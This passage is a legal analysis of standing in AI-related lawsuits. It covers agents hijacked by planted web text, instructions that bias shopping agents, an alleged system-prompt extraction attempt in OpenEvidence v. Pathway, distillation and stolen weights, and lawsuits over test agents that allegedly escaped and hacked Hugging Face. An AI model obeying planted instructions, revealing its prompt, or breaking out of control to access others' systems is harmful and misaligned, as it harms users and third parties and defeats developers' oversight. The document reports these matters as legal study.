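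She can answer that whoever planted the text started the transfer without her permission. The commentary does protect customers when a thief obtains their card or login by fraud, but this thief never obtained her login and only got the agent to use it. The rule's drafters were not thinking about software that a stranger can manipulate into making a payment, and the rule as written seems to favour PayPal. It would not help a business whose agent made the same mistake, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes.

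If PayPal refuses to refund her, she can sue it under the statute behind the rule, and she would easily have standing. If it refunds her in full, she has little left to claim from anyone else.

### Thele v. Google

In Thele v. Google, two Google users sued in 2025 over the company's AI assistant, Gemini, in Gmail and in its chat and video-meeting services. They could not point to any lost money. According to a summary by Wen, a class-action lawyer, their complaint alleged that Google used to let people choose whether to turn Gemini on, but later turned it on by default, so that users had to switch it off themselves. The plaintiffs said that Gemini tracked their private communications without consent and "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment information. They sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which restricts eavesdropping, the federal Stored Communications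 Act and other statutes.

On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise of the Northern District of California dismissed the suit for lack of standing. The plaintiffs had listed the kinds of information Gemini could reach, but had not identified anything of theirs that it had read or used. Wise held that alleging that Gemini "could be used to track their data" did not describe an injury. She also noted that they had seen no sign of Gemini using their data, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

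The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to rewrite their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed a new version.

The Gmail users' position resembles that of the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper*, who could not know whether anyone was listening, but may be stronger in one respect. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had to guess that the government would target the people they talked to. If Gemini processes every message in an account where it is turned on, Gmail users do not have to guess that it processed theirs. A screenshot of a Gemini summary above an email from someone's doctor could be good evidence, because Gemini must have processed the email to summarize it.

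Google could then cite the *TransUnion* footnote about mere processing, since Gemini shows its summary only to the person who received the message. The plaintiffs' best answer is that eavesdropping, unlike the defamation at issue in *TransUnion*, does not require an audience. Someone who opens another person's letters has invaded their privacy even if he never repeats what he read. It is harder to say whether that holds when a program does the reading and no employee ever looks, and Judge Wise did not have to decide.

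*The Collapse of Capability Theory* compares two other rulings. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge held that Google's technical ability to use customers' calls to train its AI was enough to state a claim under CIPA, whether or not it had done so. Six months later, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiff lacked standing because routine website tracking had caused no actual harm. The article calls the two standards incompatible, but *Ambriz* is about what the statute forbids, while *Popa* is about who can enforce it in federal court. A Gmail user could have a good claim under *Ambriz* and still lack standing under *Popa*, which is a reason to consider California state courts.

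### People who can switch it off

The Thele plaintiffs also wanted a court order telling Google to stop. Such an order requires a real and immediate threat of future harm, which Adolph Lyons could not show after police put him in a chokehold. Judge Wise found no such threat because the plaintiffs could remove any risk by turning the feature off.

This would be a problem for most people who choose to use an AI product. The woman who lost $5,000, for example, can unlink her PayPal account today. The objection is less persuasive when the user still wants the product, but wants it to work as promised. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit let a shopper seek an order against Kimberly-Clark over wipes it sold as flushable, because she wanted to buy such wipes again but could not trust the label. A Gmail user who wants Gemini's help without the tracking could make a similar argument.

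Other people cannot turn Gemini off. An employee may have to accept the employer's settings. Someone who writes to a Gmail user from another email service cannot change the recipient's settings, and may not know that Gemini is on.

Schoolchildren may be in this position too. On 1 December 2026 parents and students sued Google in federal court in Texas, seeking no damages, only an order to disable the AI features in its education products. *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations that filed the suit, says that schools that turn off Google's AI for students will lose access to Google Search. If that is right, the school decides whether the AI is on and loses Search if it turns it off, so Google cannot answer a pupil's request for an order as easily as it answered the Thele plaintiffs. The families would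 still have to show that the AI features are harming, or are about to harm, the children named in the suit.

### A chat about COVID tests

Even a plaintiff who knows which conversation a company captured may not have an injury. A woman who had asked about the availability of COVID tests in the online chat of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, sued Salesforce over the interception of her chat. According to MLex's *Salesforce defeats US class certification in Rite Aid chat privacy suit* (4 September 2026), a federal judge refused to let her represent a class because she lacked standing herself, since the chat had revealed nothing sensitive about her health.

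Asking whether a pharmacy has tests in stock reveals little more than asking when it closes. If she had described her symptoms or a positive result, the outcome might have been different, particularly in the Ninth Circuit, whose November ruling treated the disclosure of sensitive health information as an injury. People often tell AI assistants much more than they would type into a pharmacy's chat window, so they should find it easier to point to something private, though they still have to know which conversations the company captured.

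### The company has the logs

Google may well have records of which messages Gemini processed, but Gmail users cannot see them. Plaintiffs normally get a company's records through discovery, which usually starts in earnest only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The Thele plaintiffs therefore had to make allegations about what Gemini had processed before they could see those records.

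A judge can ease this problem by allowing discovery only on standing before ruling on it. A narrow request has a better chance. The Thele plaintiffs, for example, could ask for the log entries for their own two accounts over a few months and a description of what Gemini does to a message when the setting is on. Google could provide both without exposing anyone else's mail. Judges don't have to allow this, and few would on a hunch, but a screenshot of a summary would make the request much more reasonable.

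The woman with the hijacked agent would want the logs of the pages it opened in the minutes before the payment. She should write to the deployer straight away and ask it to keep them, because companies routinely delete old logs. The logs may still be unreliable if the agent wrote them itself.

Missing records can hurt plaintiffs even if the defendant destroyed them. In one case, users accuse Google of getting around the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser to track them. Law360's *Google Beats Cert. Bid Over User Tracking In Safari Browser* reports that a federal court in Delaware refused to certify a class because the plaintiffs could not show that encryption keys Google had destroyed would have reliably identified its members.

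A case that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail after discovery. Two customers of PetMed Express, an online pet pharmacy, said that it had disclosed their information through other companies' website tools. Their claims survived a motion to dismiss, but discovery showed the customers' "utter disregard" for the information they called private, according to Inside Class Actions' *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag* (2026), and on 31 July 2026 a federal court in Florida dismissed the claims for lack of standing. Customers of the shoe retailer Rack Room Shoes failed to get a class approved because there was too little evidence that anyone had intercepted their information (Law360, *Rack Room Shoe Shoppers Can't Get Cert. In Privacy Suit*). Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen (2026), in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification*, say that plaintiffs who get past a motion to dismiss in such cases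 still face substantial obstacles to getting a class approved.

Plaintiffs sometimes win. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a California federal judge approved four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. Nearly anything a person does on such a site is fairly private, so the Rite Aid problem is smaller there. Law360's *Google Users' Atty Fee To Be In 'Realm' Of $147M, Judge Says* reports that a class won $425 million from Google for unlawfully collecting user information.

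### Answers bent by planted text

Some people plant text to change what an assistant recommends. About 1,500 of the 15,400 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. One recurring instruction told AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. Unit 42 found hidden text on a Costa Rican spa's website that was meant to make an AI write only praise.

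The most effective attacks of this kind are hard to notice because the user gets something close to what they wanted. Wang and colleagues planted text to make agents buy a particular product. The two agent programs bought it in 71% and 79% of runs when it was the type of product the user had asked for, and in about 30% when it was a different type. In a smaller experiment, agents chose between three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi. They picked the 15-pack 10% of the time before the researchers added false promotional claims to its picture, and 77% afterwards.

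Suppose that planted text gets an assistant to sell 200,000 people a $45 pair of running shoes when an equally good pair costs $40. Each buyer loses $5, and together they lose $1 million. A $5 loss is enough for standing if the buyer can discover and prove it, but few would look because the shoes are fine.

A buyer who did find out would have trouble proving that the text changed their purchase. If the Diet Pepsi figures applied to shoes, about 13% of the people who got the promoted pair would have ended up with it anyway. The text would have changed the purchase for the other 87%, but nobody could tell which buyers were in which group. The majority in *TransUnion* wanted proof about individuals, not an estimate from a proportion. On 20 July 2026, a California federal court refused to certify a class in *Lewis v. Magnite*, a CIPA suit, because it would have had to examine separately whether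 each member had suffered a concrete injury. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first to apply *Popa* to standing at the class certification stage.

Unlike records of human shoppers, the assistant's logs could let an expert rerun each buyer's request many times, with and without the planted text, and compare the results. This would produce a probability for each buyer, which is better evidence than an average across all buyers, though a strict judge might still not accept it. The deployer would also need to have kept both the requests and the version of the model that answered them.

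The sellers who lost the sales are probably better plaintiffs. A shoe company that lost thousands of customers has a large loss and the accounts to prove it. If a rival planted the instruction, the company can sue the rival directly, perhaps under federal false advertising law. It would have to show that the instruction caused the lost sales, but it would not need anyone's logs to prove that the instruction existed. The instruction is in the code of a public web page, and the company can save a copy before the rival deletes it.

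## Stolen models: OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A shoe company that loses sales because of a rival's hidden instruction can sue over lost trade, a kind of complaint courts have heard for centuries. A company is in a similar position when a rival tries to copy its AI. OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' clinical questions, sued Pathway Medical, a smaller competitor, in Massachusetts in February 2025 over an alleged attempt to do this.

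### Questions about Dilantin

OpenEvidence gives health professionals free, unlimited use of its best model. To register, they enter their National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers. Everyone else gets two questions a week on a lesser version.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, co-founder and chief medical officer of Pathway Medical in Montreal, registered for OpenEvidence in September 2024 using the NPI of a real professional in Florida, and on 9 November typed dozens of prompts meant to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. One asked about the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, then told the chatbot to ignore the question and give its system prompt. Another asked which medication would make a patient answer questions the way OpenEvidence does,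 and explained that "medication" meant "instruction". He also allegedly typed "Haha pwned!!", gamers' slang for thrashing an opponent.

OpenEvidence sent a warning letter in December and says Pathway tried to get in again afterwards. Its suit accused Pathway and Mullie of:

- stealing trade secrets, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act;
- accessing a computer without authority, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
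- getting around technical protections on copyrighted work, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act;
- breaking its terms of use;
- competing unfairly, under Massachusetts law.

OpenEvidence claimed that it had lost market share and much of the value of its trade secret, and that it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts.

The complaint quotes Mullie's prompts but none of the chatbot's replies. It alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained the system prompt, perhaps in fragments over several months. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) focuses on this gap. It describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope, and argues that the trade secrets statute covers acquiring a secret but not attempting to acquire one. OpenEvidence presumably had the replies,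 so leaving them out suggests that this chat revealed little.

Pathway's other arguments were more mixed. It pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a system prompt is not automatically a secret, and that OpenEvidence had not described what was special about its own prompt. It argued that nobody needs authority to use a website open to the public, but OpenEvidence's unlimited version was not open to the public. Pathway stressed that Mullie, a Canadian doctor with no NPI, had used his real name. It also accused OpenEvidence's lead engineer of posing as a physician to try Pathway's product.

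### Three suits and no ruling

OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025 that called the affair an "elaborate conspiracy", as Perko recounts in *Defending the Algorithm*. That month Doximity, another medical AI company, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct, and in October it dropped the Pathway suit to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The dismissal was "without prejudice", so OpenEvidence could sue again.

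A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled about a week later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) gives the details that were public. Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reported on 20 October that the last two companies had also settled.

So no judge decided whether tricking a chatbot into revealing its instructions is theft. Trade secret law forbids "improper means" but allows reverse engineering, such as taking apart a product you bought to see how it works. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) suggests that courts would probably call prompt injection improper because it works by deception. Its best precedent is a 1970 case in which the court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air was improper, although the photographer had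 not trespassed.

Doximity argued that the information could not be secret if, as OpenEvidence alleged, any member of the public could easily get it by asking. OpenEvidence then removed the trade secret claim from that suit, Bush and Gray report. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) identifies the same weakness. An NPI is easy to find, so a defendant can argue that the information was effectively unprotected.

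### Why the owner gets into court

None of these difficulties concerns standing. A business that loses a secret loses its value, which is a financial loss. The injury is the owner's own, and it can usually name the rival responsible. A court can award damages or order the rival to stop using what it took.

Standing would be harder if Pathway had obtained nothing. Pathway's memorandum cites *TransUnion* for the rule that federal claims need a concrete injury, but it asked the judge to dismiss the suit for failing to state a legal claim, not for lack of standing. OpenEvidence spent its $5,000 after an actual attempt by a known competitor that, it said, had come back, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper* were spending money to avoid surveillance that might never have happened.

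A company that gets into court can still lose. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* describes a suit in which Elon Musk's AI company accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees had taken. The judge permanently dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets. Companies keep bringing such suits partly because other intellectual property law protects AI poorly, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

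### Sixteen million questions

A rival can also copy a model by distillation, without learning any of its instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026.

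Anthropic would have little trouble showing standing, because it says the laboratories broke its terms of service and took a shortcut to abilities that cost it a great deal to develop. It appears not to have sued them. It published its findings, called on the industry and policymakers to act together, and accused Alibaba in a letter in June. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

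A lawsuit would probably achieve less. An American court might award damages, but Anthropic would then have to collect them from a company whose assets are mostly in China. The trade secret claim would also be awkward, since the laboratories collected answers that Anthropic gives to any customer who asks. Anthropic would be left mainly with claims over the broken terms of service and the false accounts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls distillation a widely used industry technique. Anthropic agrees and says it distils its own models, but it objects to rivals distilling them through fraudulent accounts.

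Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. If so, the people most at risk are third parties rather than Anthropic's shareholders or customers. The same is true if someone steals the model's weights.

### Can a member of the public sue?

Suppose a developer stores a powerful model's weights on a badly protected server, and a thief copies them. The thief can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot cut off access, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A retired teacher reads about the theft and sues the developer for carelessness, because criminals may use the model against people like her.

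She has no loss yet, and she can't say who will attack her. The developer's carelessness would harm her only through the independent choices of a thief, possibly a buyer, and a criminal. That sort of chain defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. Almost everyone in the country could also make the same complaint, so a judge may well call it a matter for Congress.

Her most helpful precedent is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), which concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed some production to continue for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, sued, though nobody could say which of them would fall ill. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. first dismissed the case for lack of standing,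 then reheard it and reversed itself. Even by the estimate of an industry group that sided with the EPA, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting a non-fatal skin cancer. The court inferred that two to four of the environmental group's members would get skin cancer because of the rule, which was enough for standing. It then ruled against the group on the merits.

### The arithmetic for a stolen model

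The same calculation applies to a hypothetical theft. If criminals used the stolen model to defraud 1,700 Americans who would not otherwise have been defrauded, that would be 1 in every 200,000 people in a population of 340 million. An association with 500,000 members, including the teacher, would have 2.5 victims on average. If the frauds are independent, the chance that at least one member is a victim is about 92%.

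Under the reasoning in *NRDC*, the association has standing. In the Fourth Circuit, a member suing alone over the risk would have to show a probability of harm above 33%, about 66,000 times her own risk.

The result is different for a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills 1 American in 100. Each person's risk is again 1 in 200,000, and the average number of victims in the association is again 2.5. But in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 no member is hurt, and in the remaining case about 5,000 die. A court could not infer that two to four members will be harmed, because the most likely number by far is zero. If courts weighed probability against the size of the harm, as Sand proposes, the epidemic would count for more than the frauds. But a court that requires a likely injury would reject the epidemic claim, even though an epidemic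 is what worries people most about stolen models.

### Where the 1,700 would come from

In *NRDC*, scientists could estimate how much ozone a given amount of methyl bromide destroys, how much more ultraviolet light gets through, and how many cancers result. Nobody has a comparable model of crime. The association's expert would have to estimate how many criminals will get the stolen AI model, how many people they will attack, and how often they will succeed.

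The expert would also have to subtract the crimes that would have happened anyway, because criminals can already download capable models for free. The developer may have tested how much its model helps an attacker. A result showing that it helps a lot would be useful evidence that the model is dangerous, but it would not show how many people would be defrauded. There is currently no way to prove the 1,700 figure.

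Later cases have also made *NRDC* a less secure precedent. The court had expressly taken no position on whether judges should use numbers in this way at all. A year later, in a case about tyre-pressure monitors, the same court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an organisation with hundreds of thousands of members must, statistically, have some whom a government policy would affect, and required it to name one. The association can respond that most members in *Summers* might never have visited the forests in question, whereas everyone is exposed to ultraviolet light and to fraud. It could also name the teacher, but it would then have to rely on her individual risk of 1 in 200,000.

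Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to find a remedy. *TransUnion* rules out damages for the risk alone, and an order to secure the server would not recover the stolen copies. The environmental group could ask the court to strike down a rule. The closest the association could come is to sue before any theft, when better security would still help. But its expert would then also have to account for the chance that no theft occurs. If the chance of a theft is 1 in 10, the expected number of victims among the members falls from 2.5 to 0.25.

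If a criminal does defraud the teacher, her injury is obvious, but she has to show that the criminal used the stolen model. A developer may have a log when a criminal misuses a chatbot on its own servers, but it has no record of what a stolen model writes on the thief's machines. She would probably need the police to find the weights on the criminal's computer, along with files that name her. States have more freedom than individuals to sue over danger to the public.

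### People whose details are in the weights

People whose personal information the model has memorised have a different claim. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Some of the passages it reproduced had appeared in only one document. Someone who steals such a model also takes that information. The people affected are identifiable, and their harm resembles that of an ordinary data breach.

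Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' notes and a thief copies the weights. A patient in New York could rely on *McMorris*. Medical notes are sensitive, which helps her, but the most important factor under *McMorris* is whether someone deliberately targeted the data, and the hospital will argue that this thief wanted a useful model. The patient can answer that a model trained on medical notes is an obvious place to look for them. The hospital can also compare the weights to the letter in the desk drawer from *TransUnion*, since they are only numbers and nobody may ever have extracted her notes from them.

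She can check this in a way that most breach victims cannot. If the thief has posted the weights online, an expert can download them and prompt the model for her details. The expert would need to compare the answers with her real records, because models also generate plausible but false ones. A match would be good evidence even in Virginia, where *Holmes* requires publicity, as long as extracting the notes doesn't take much specialised effort.

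The claim is much weaker if the model learned her phone number from a public web page, because she had already lost control of the number. The claim is also weaker if the developer had offered the same model to the public as a chatbot before the theft. Anyone could have extracted the number then, so she would have trouble tracing her loss to the stolen copy.

### Raw Story v. OpenAI

In suits over AI training, standing can depend on whether the model's output matches the plaintiff's work. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, sued OpenAI for stripping authors' names and copyright notices from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT on them. In *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon in New York dismissed the suit for lack of standing. The sites had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced any of their articles without the notices, and she thought it unlikely to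 do so, given how much text it was trained on.

Another judge in the same court let The Intercept, a news site, continue with a similar claim. He compared the site's loss to copyright infringement, which does not require the copier to publish anything. A patient could try the same argument, but privacy law would help her less because the traditional wrong closest to a leak is disclosure.

Programmers sued over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. In 2023 a federal judge in California refused to let them claim damages because none had shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code, but he let them seek a court order based on the risk that it would. In 2024 he let three of them claim damages after they amended the complaint to include examples of Copilot producing their code.

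## The Hugging Face attack and three suits in California's courts

The programmers suing over GitHub Copilot could claim damages only after they had found their own code in its output. Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and data, would have no such difficulty suing OpenAI. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI accepts that the agents were its own. Hugging Face has not sued, but three sets of plaintiffs have sued in California's state courts over this attack and others like it. None of them owns the computers that the agents broke into.

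### What happened in July

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part, looking for data that would raise their scores on a hacking test. OpenAI was running the test without the filters meant to stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

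The alleged damage to Hugging Face includes stolen login credentials and access to parts of the systems that run its service, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Developers who kept private data on the site may be victims too, but they would have to show that the agents took something of theirs.

Nobody outside OpenAI had hijacked these agents, but the legal question is close to the one a hijacking raises. In both cases an AI agent has harmed a stranger, who must connect the harm to the company behind the agent. The connection is easier to show here because OpenAI can blame only its own software, whereas a company whose assistant obeyed a hidden message can blame whoever wrote it.

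### The obvious plaintiff

Hugging Face could sue in state or federal court. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, gives a claim to the owner of a computer or data who suffers damage or loss. The federal statute that OpenEvidence used against Pathway provides a similar claim. Standing would be simple to show, because paying engineers to spend days removing intruders and replacing credentials is a financial loss.

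Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group behind the first of the three suits, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One likely reason is that Hugging Face hosts models from most of the big developers, including OpenAI, and would be suing a company it does business with. Another is that OpenAI's lawyers could demand internal records about Hugging Face's security and argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault. The two companies may also have settled privately, or Hugging Face may be waiting. It has two years to sue under the federal statute and three under California's.

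### LASST and the Unfair Competition Law

Whitmer's group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is a nonprofit based in New York. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It mainly alleges that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law by knowingly getting into Hugging Face's computers, or causing its agents to. Only the owner of the computers or data can sue under that law directly, so LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A breach of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice under the UCL, and a plaintiff can sue over it even if the other law gives them no claim.

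LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. OpenAI and other technology leaders had signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, which LASST regards as making everyone else pay for risks that OpenAI creates (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The suit asks for a court order and lawyers' fees but not damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the UCL. Their remedies are limited to an order and the return of money the defendant took from them. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI could object that judges are reluctant to issue orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law. LASST answers that a company that breaks a court order is in contempt, and that OpenAI's agents are likely to break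 out again. To support the second point, it cites other attacks that came to light after July, including one on Australian government websites. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit".

### Dozens of hours

Article III does not bind California's courts, but the UCL has its own standing rule. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice. For some people, this is harder to meet than the federal test. Bohnak, whose Social Security number reached a hacker, could rely on her loss of privacy in federal court, but under the UCL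 she would have to rely on the money she had spent.

LASST says its employees diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. It had given three such briefings when it sued. Whether this lost staff time is enough depends mainly on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of disciplining doctors who sent patients to surgery centres outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising members and pressing for change. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money in the required sense when it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The mission must be genuine, and hours spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it do not count.

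A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion had challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The groups said the decisions had forced them to divert money and time to studies, petitions and public education. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did. The Court left in place a 1982 decision allowing a fair-housing group to sue a property company that had lied to the group's black tester about which flats were vacant. Those lies had directly interfered with the group's work of helping people find homes.

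LASST's briefings look much more like the anti-abortion groups' public education than like the housing group's counselling, so its claim would almost certainly fail in federal court.

In state court, the small number of hours should not matter much. The California Supreme Court has said that any nontrivial amount of money is enough, and 36 hours at $60 an hour would come to $2,160. OpenAI has better objections:

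- LASST exists to work on the dangers of new technology, so briefing people about an AI accident may be its normal job and not a diversion from it.
- LASST is a group of lawyers, and research for a briefing in August could easily be research for a complaint in September.
- Aetna's policy hit the association's own members, while the victim here is an unrelated company.

Timesheets would help with the first two. LASST is in a fairly good position if they show that staff put off a planned project to brief a regulator, and that the lawyers who drafted the complaint recorded their time separately. The third is harder to answer with evidence, but the ruling in *Aetna* depended on the threat to the organisation's mission, and a group devoted to safe technology can plausibly say that hundreds of escaped agents threatened its own.

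OpenAI could also attack *Aetna* itself. In Proposition 64, voters declared that they meant to stop suits by lawyers whose clients had no injury under the federal constitution's standing rules. The U.S. Supreme Court has since made clear that advocacy costs are not such an injury, so OpenAI can argue that they no longer satisfy the UCL either. A San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Aetna* regardless, so OpenAI would have to make that argument to the California Supreme Court, and getting there could take years.

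### "The AI did it"

On the merits, OpenAI's most natural defence is that it never told the agents to attack anyone. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, removes part of that defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to LASST's complaint, legislators passed the rule, known as AB 316, after warnings that AI could act outside human control.

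The rule bars only one defense, and the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the blame. Suppose a delivery firm tells an AI agent to find cheaper fuel, and the agent breaks into a supplier's price database. The firm cannot argue that the software acted on its own. But if the supplier sues for negligence, the supplier must still show that a careful firm would have prevented the break-in, and the firm can respond that nobody could have foreseen it.

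LASST must show more than carelessness, because the anti-hacking law applies to people who act knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Its best evidence is the timing. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. California's attorney general alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Ignoring the signs may amount to wilful blindness, but missing them would be only carelessness, which is not enough for the anti-hacking claim.

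OpenAI may also argue that section 1714.46 doesn't apply to LASST because the rule concerns harm to the plaintiff. It could say that the agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST's staff spent their hours because LASST decided to respond. A court that accepted this argument would probably doubt LASST's standing too, since both points depend on whether OpenAI's conduct caused the lost hours.

### Four nonprofits against five companies

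The second suit is much more ambitious. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, again in San Francisco under the UCL. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed it, and Whitmer is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

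They want a judge to halt development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the five practices they call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work;
3. releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
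4. releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
5. releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

The companies had not filed a response by 13 November. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the others did not immediately reply.

The complaint relies heavily on the executives' statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Such statements are good evidence that the companies foresaw serious harm, but they do little to establish standing. In federal court, a 25% risk is below the 33% that the Fourth Circuit found too low in *Beck*, and Amodei did not say when the harm would come or whom it would hurt.

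Under the UCL, each nonprofit must already have lost money because of the practices it is challenging. Staff time spent responding to the Hugging Face attack might be enough for the fourth and fifth practices, on the same reasoning as LASST's. The first two are harder, because an organisation that has spent money warning about superintelligence has mostly been responding to a prediction, whereas Aetna's policy was already in force when the doctors' association spent staff time responding to it.

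The nonprofits must also name a law that the companies are breaking. The anti-hacking law may cover the fourth practice. No statute forbids building superintelligence, which is presumably why the nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safe roads or clean water. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way, and a judge might not let the nonprofits avoid that limit by suing under the UCL.

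California judges can also decline to grant a UCL order that would require them to settle complex policy questions better left to legislators or regulators, and the companies will surely ask them to do so. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill that is before Congress but has not passed. LASST's request for an order against unauthorised access is far easier for a judge to grant and supervise.

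### The state's own suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November in the name of the People of the State of California. He alleges public nuisance and violations of the UCL. He wants civil penalties and an order to stop the dangerous conduct and remove the danger it has created.

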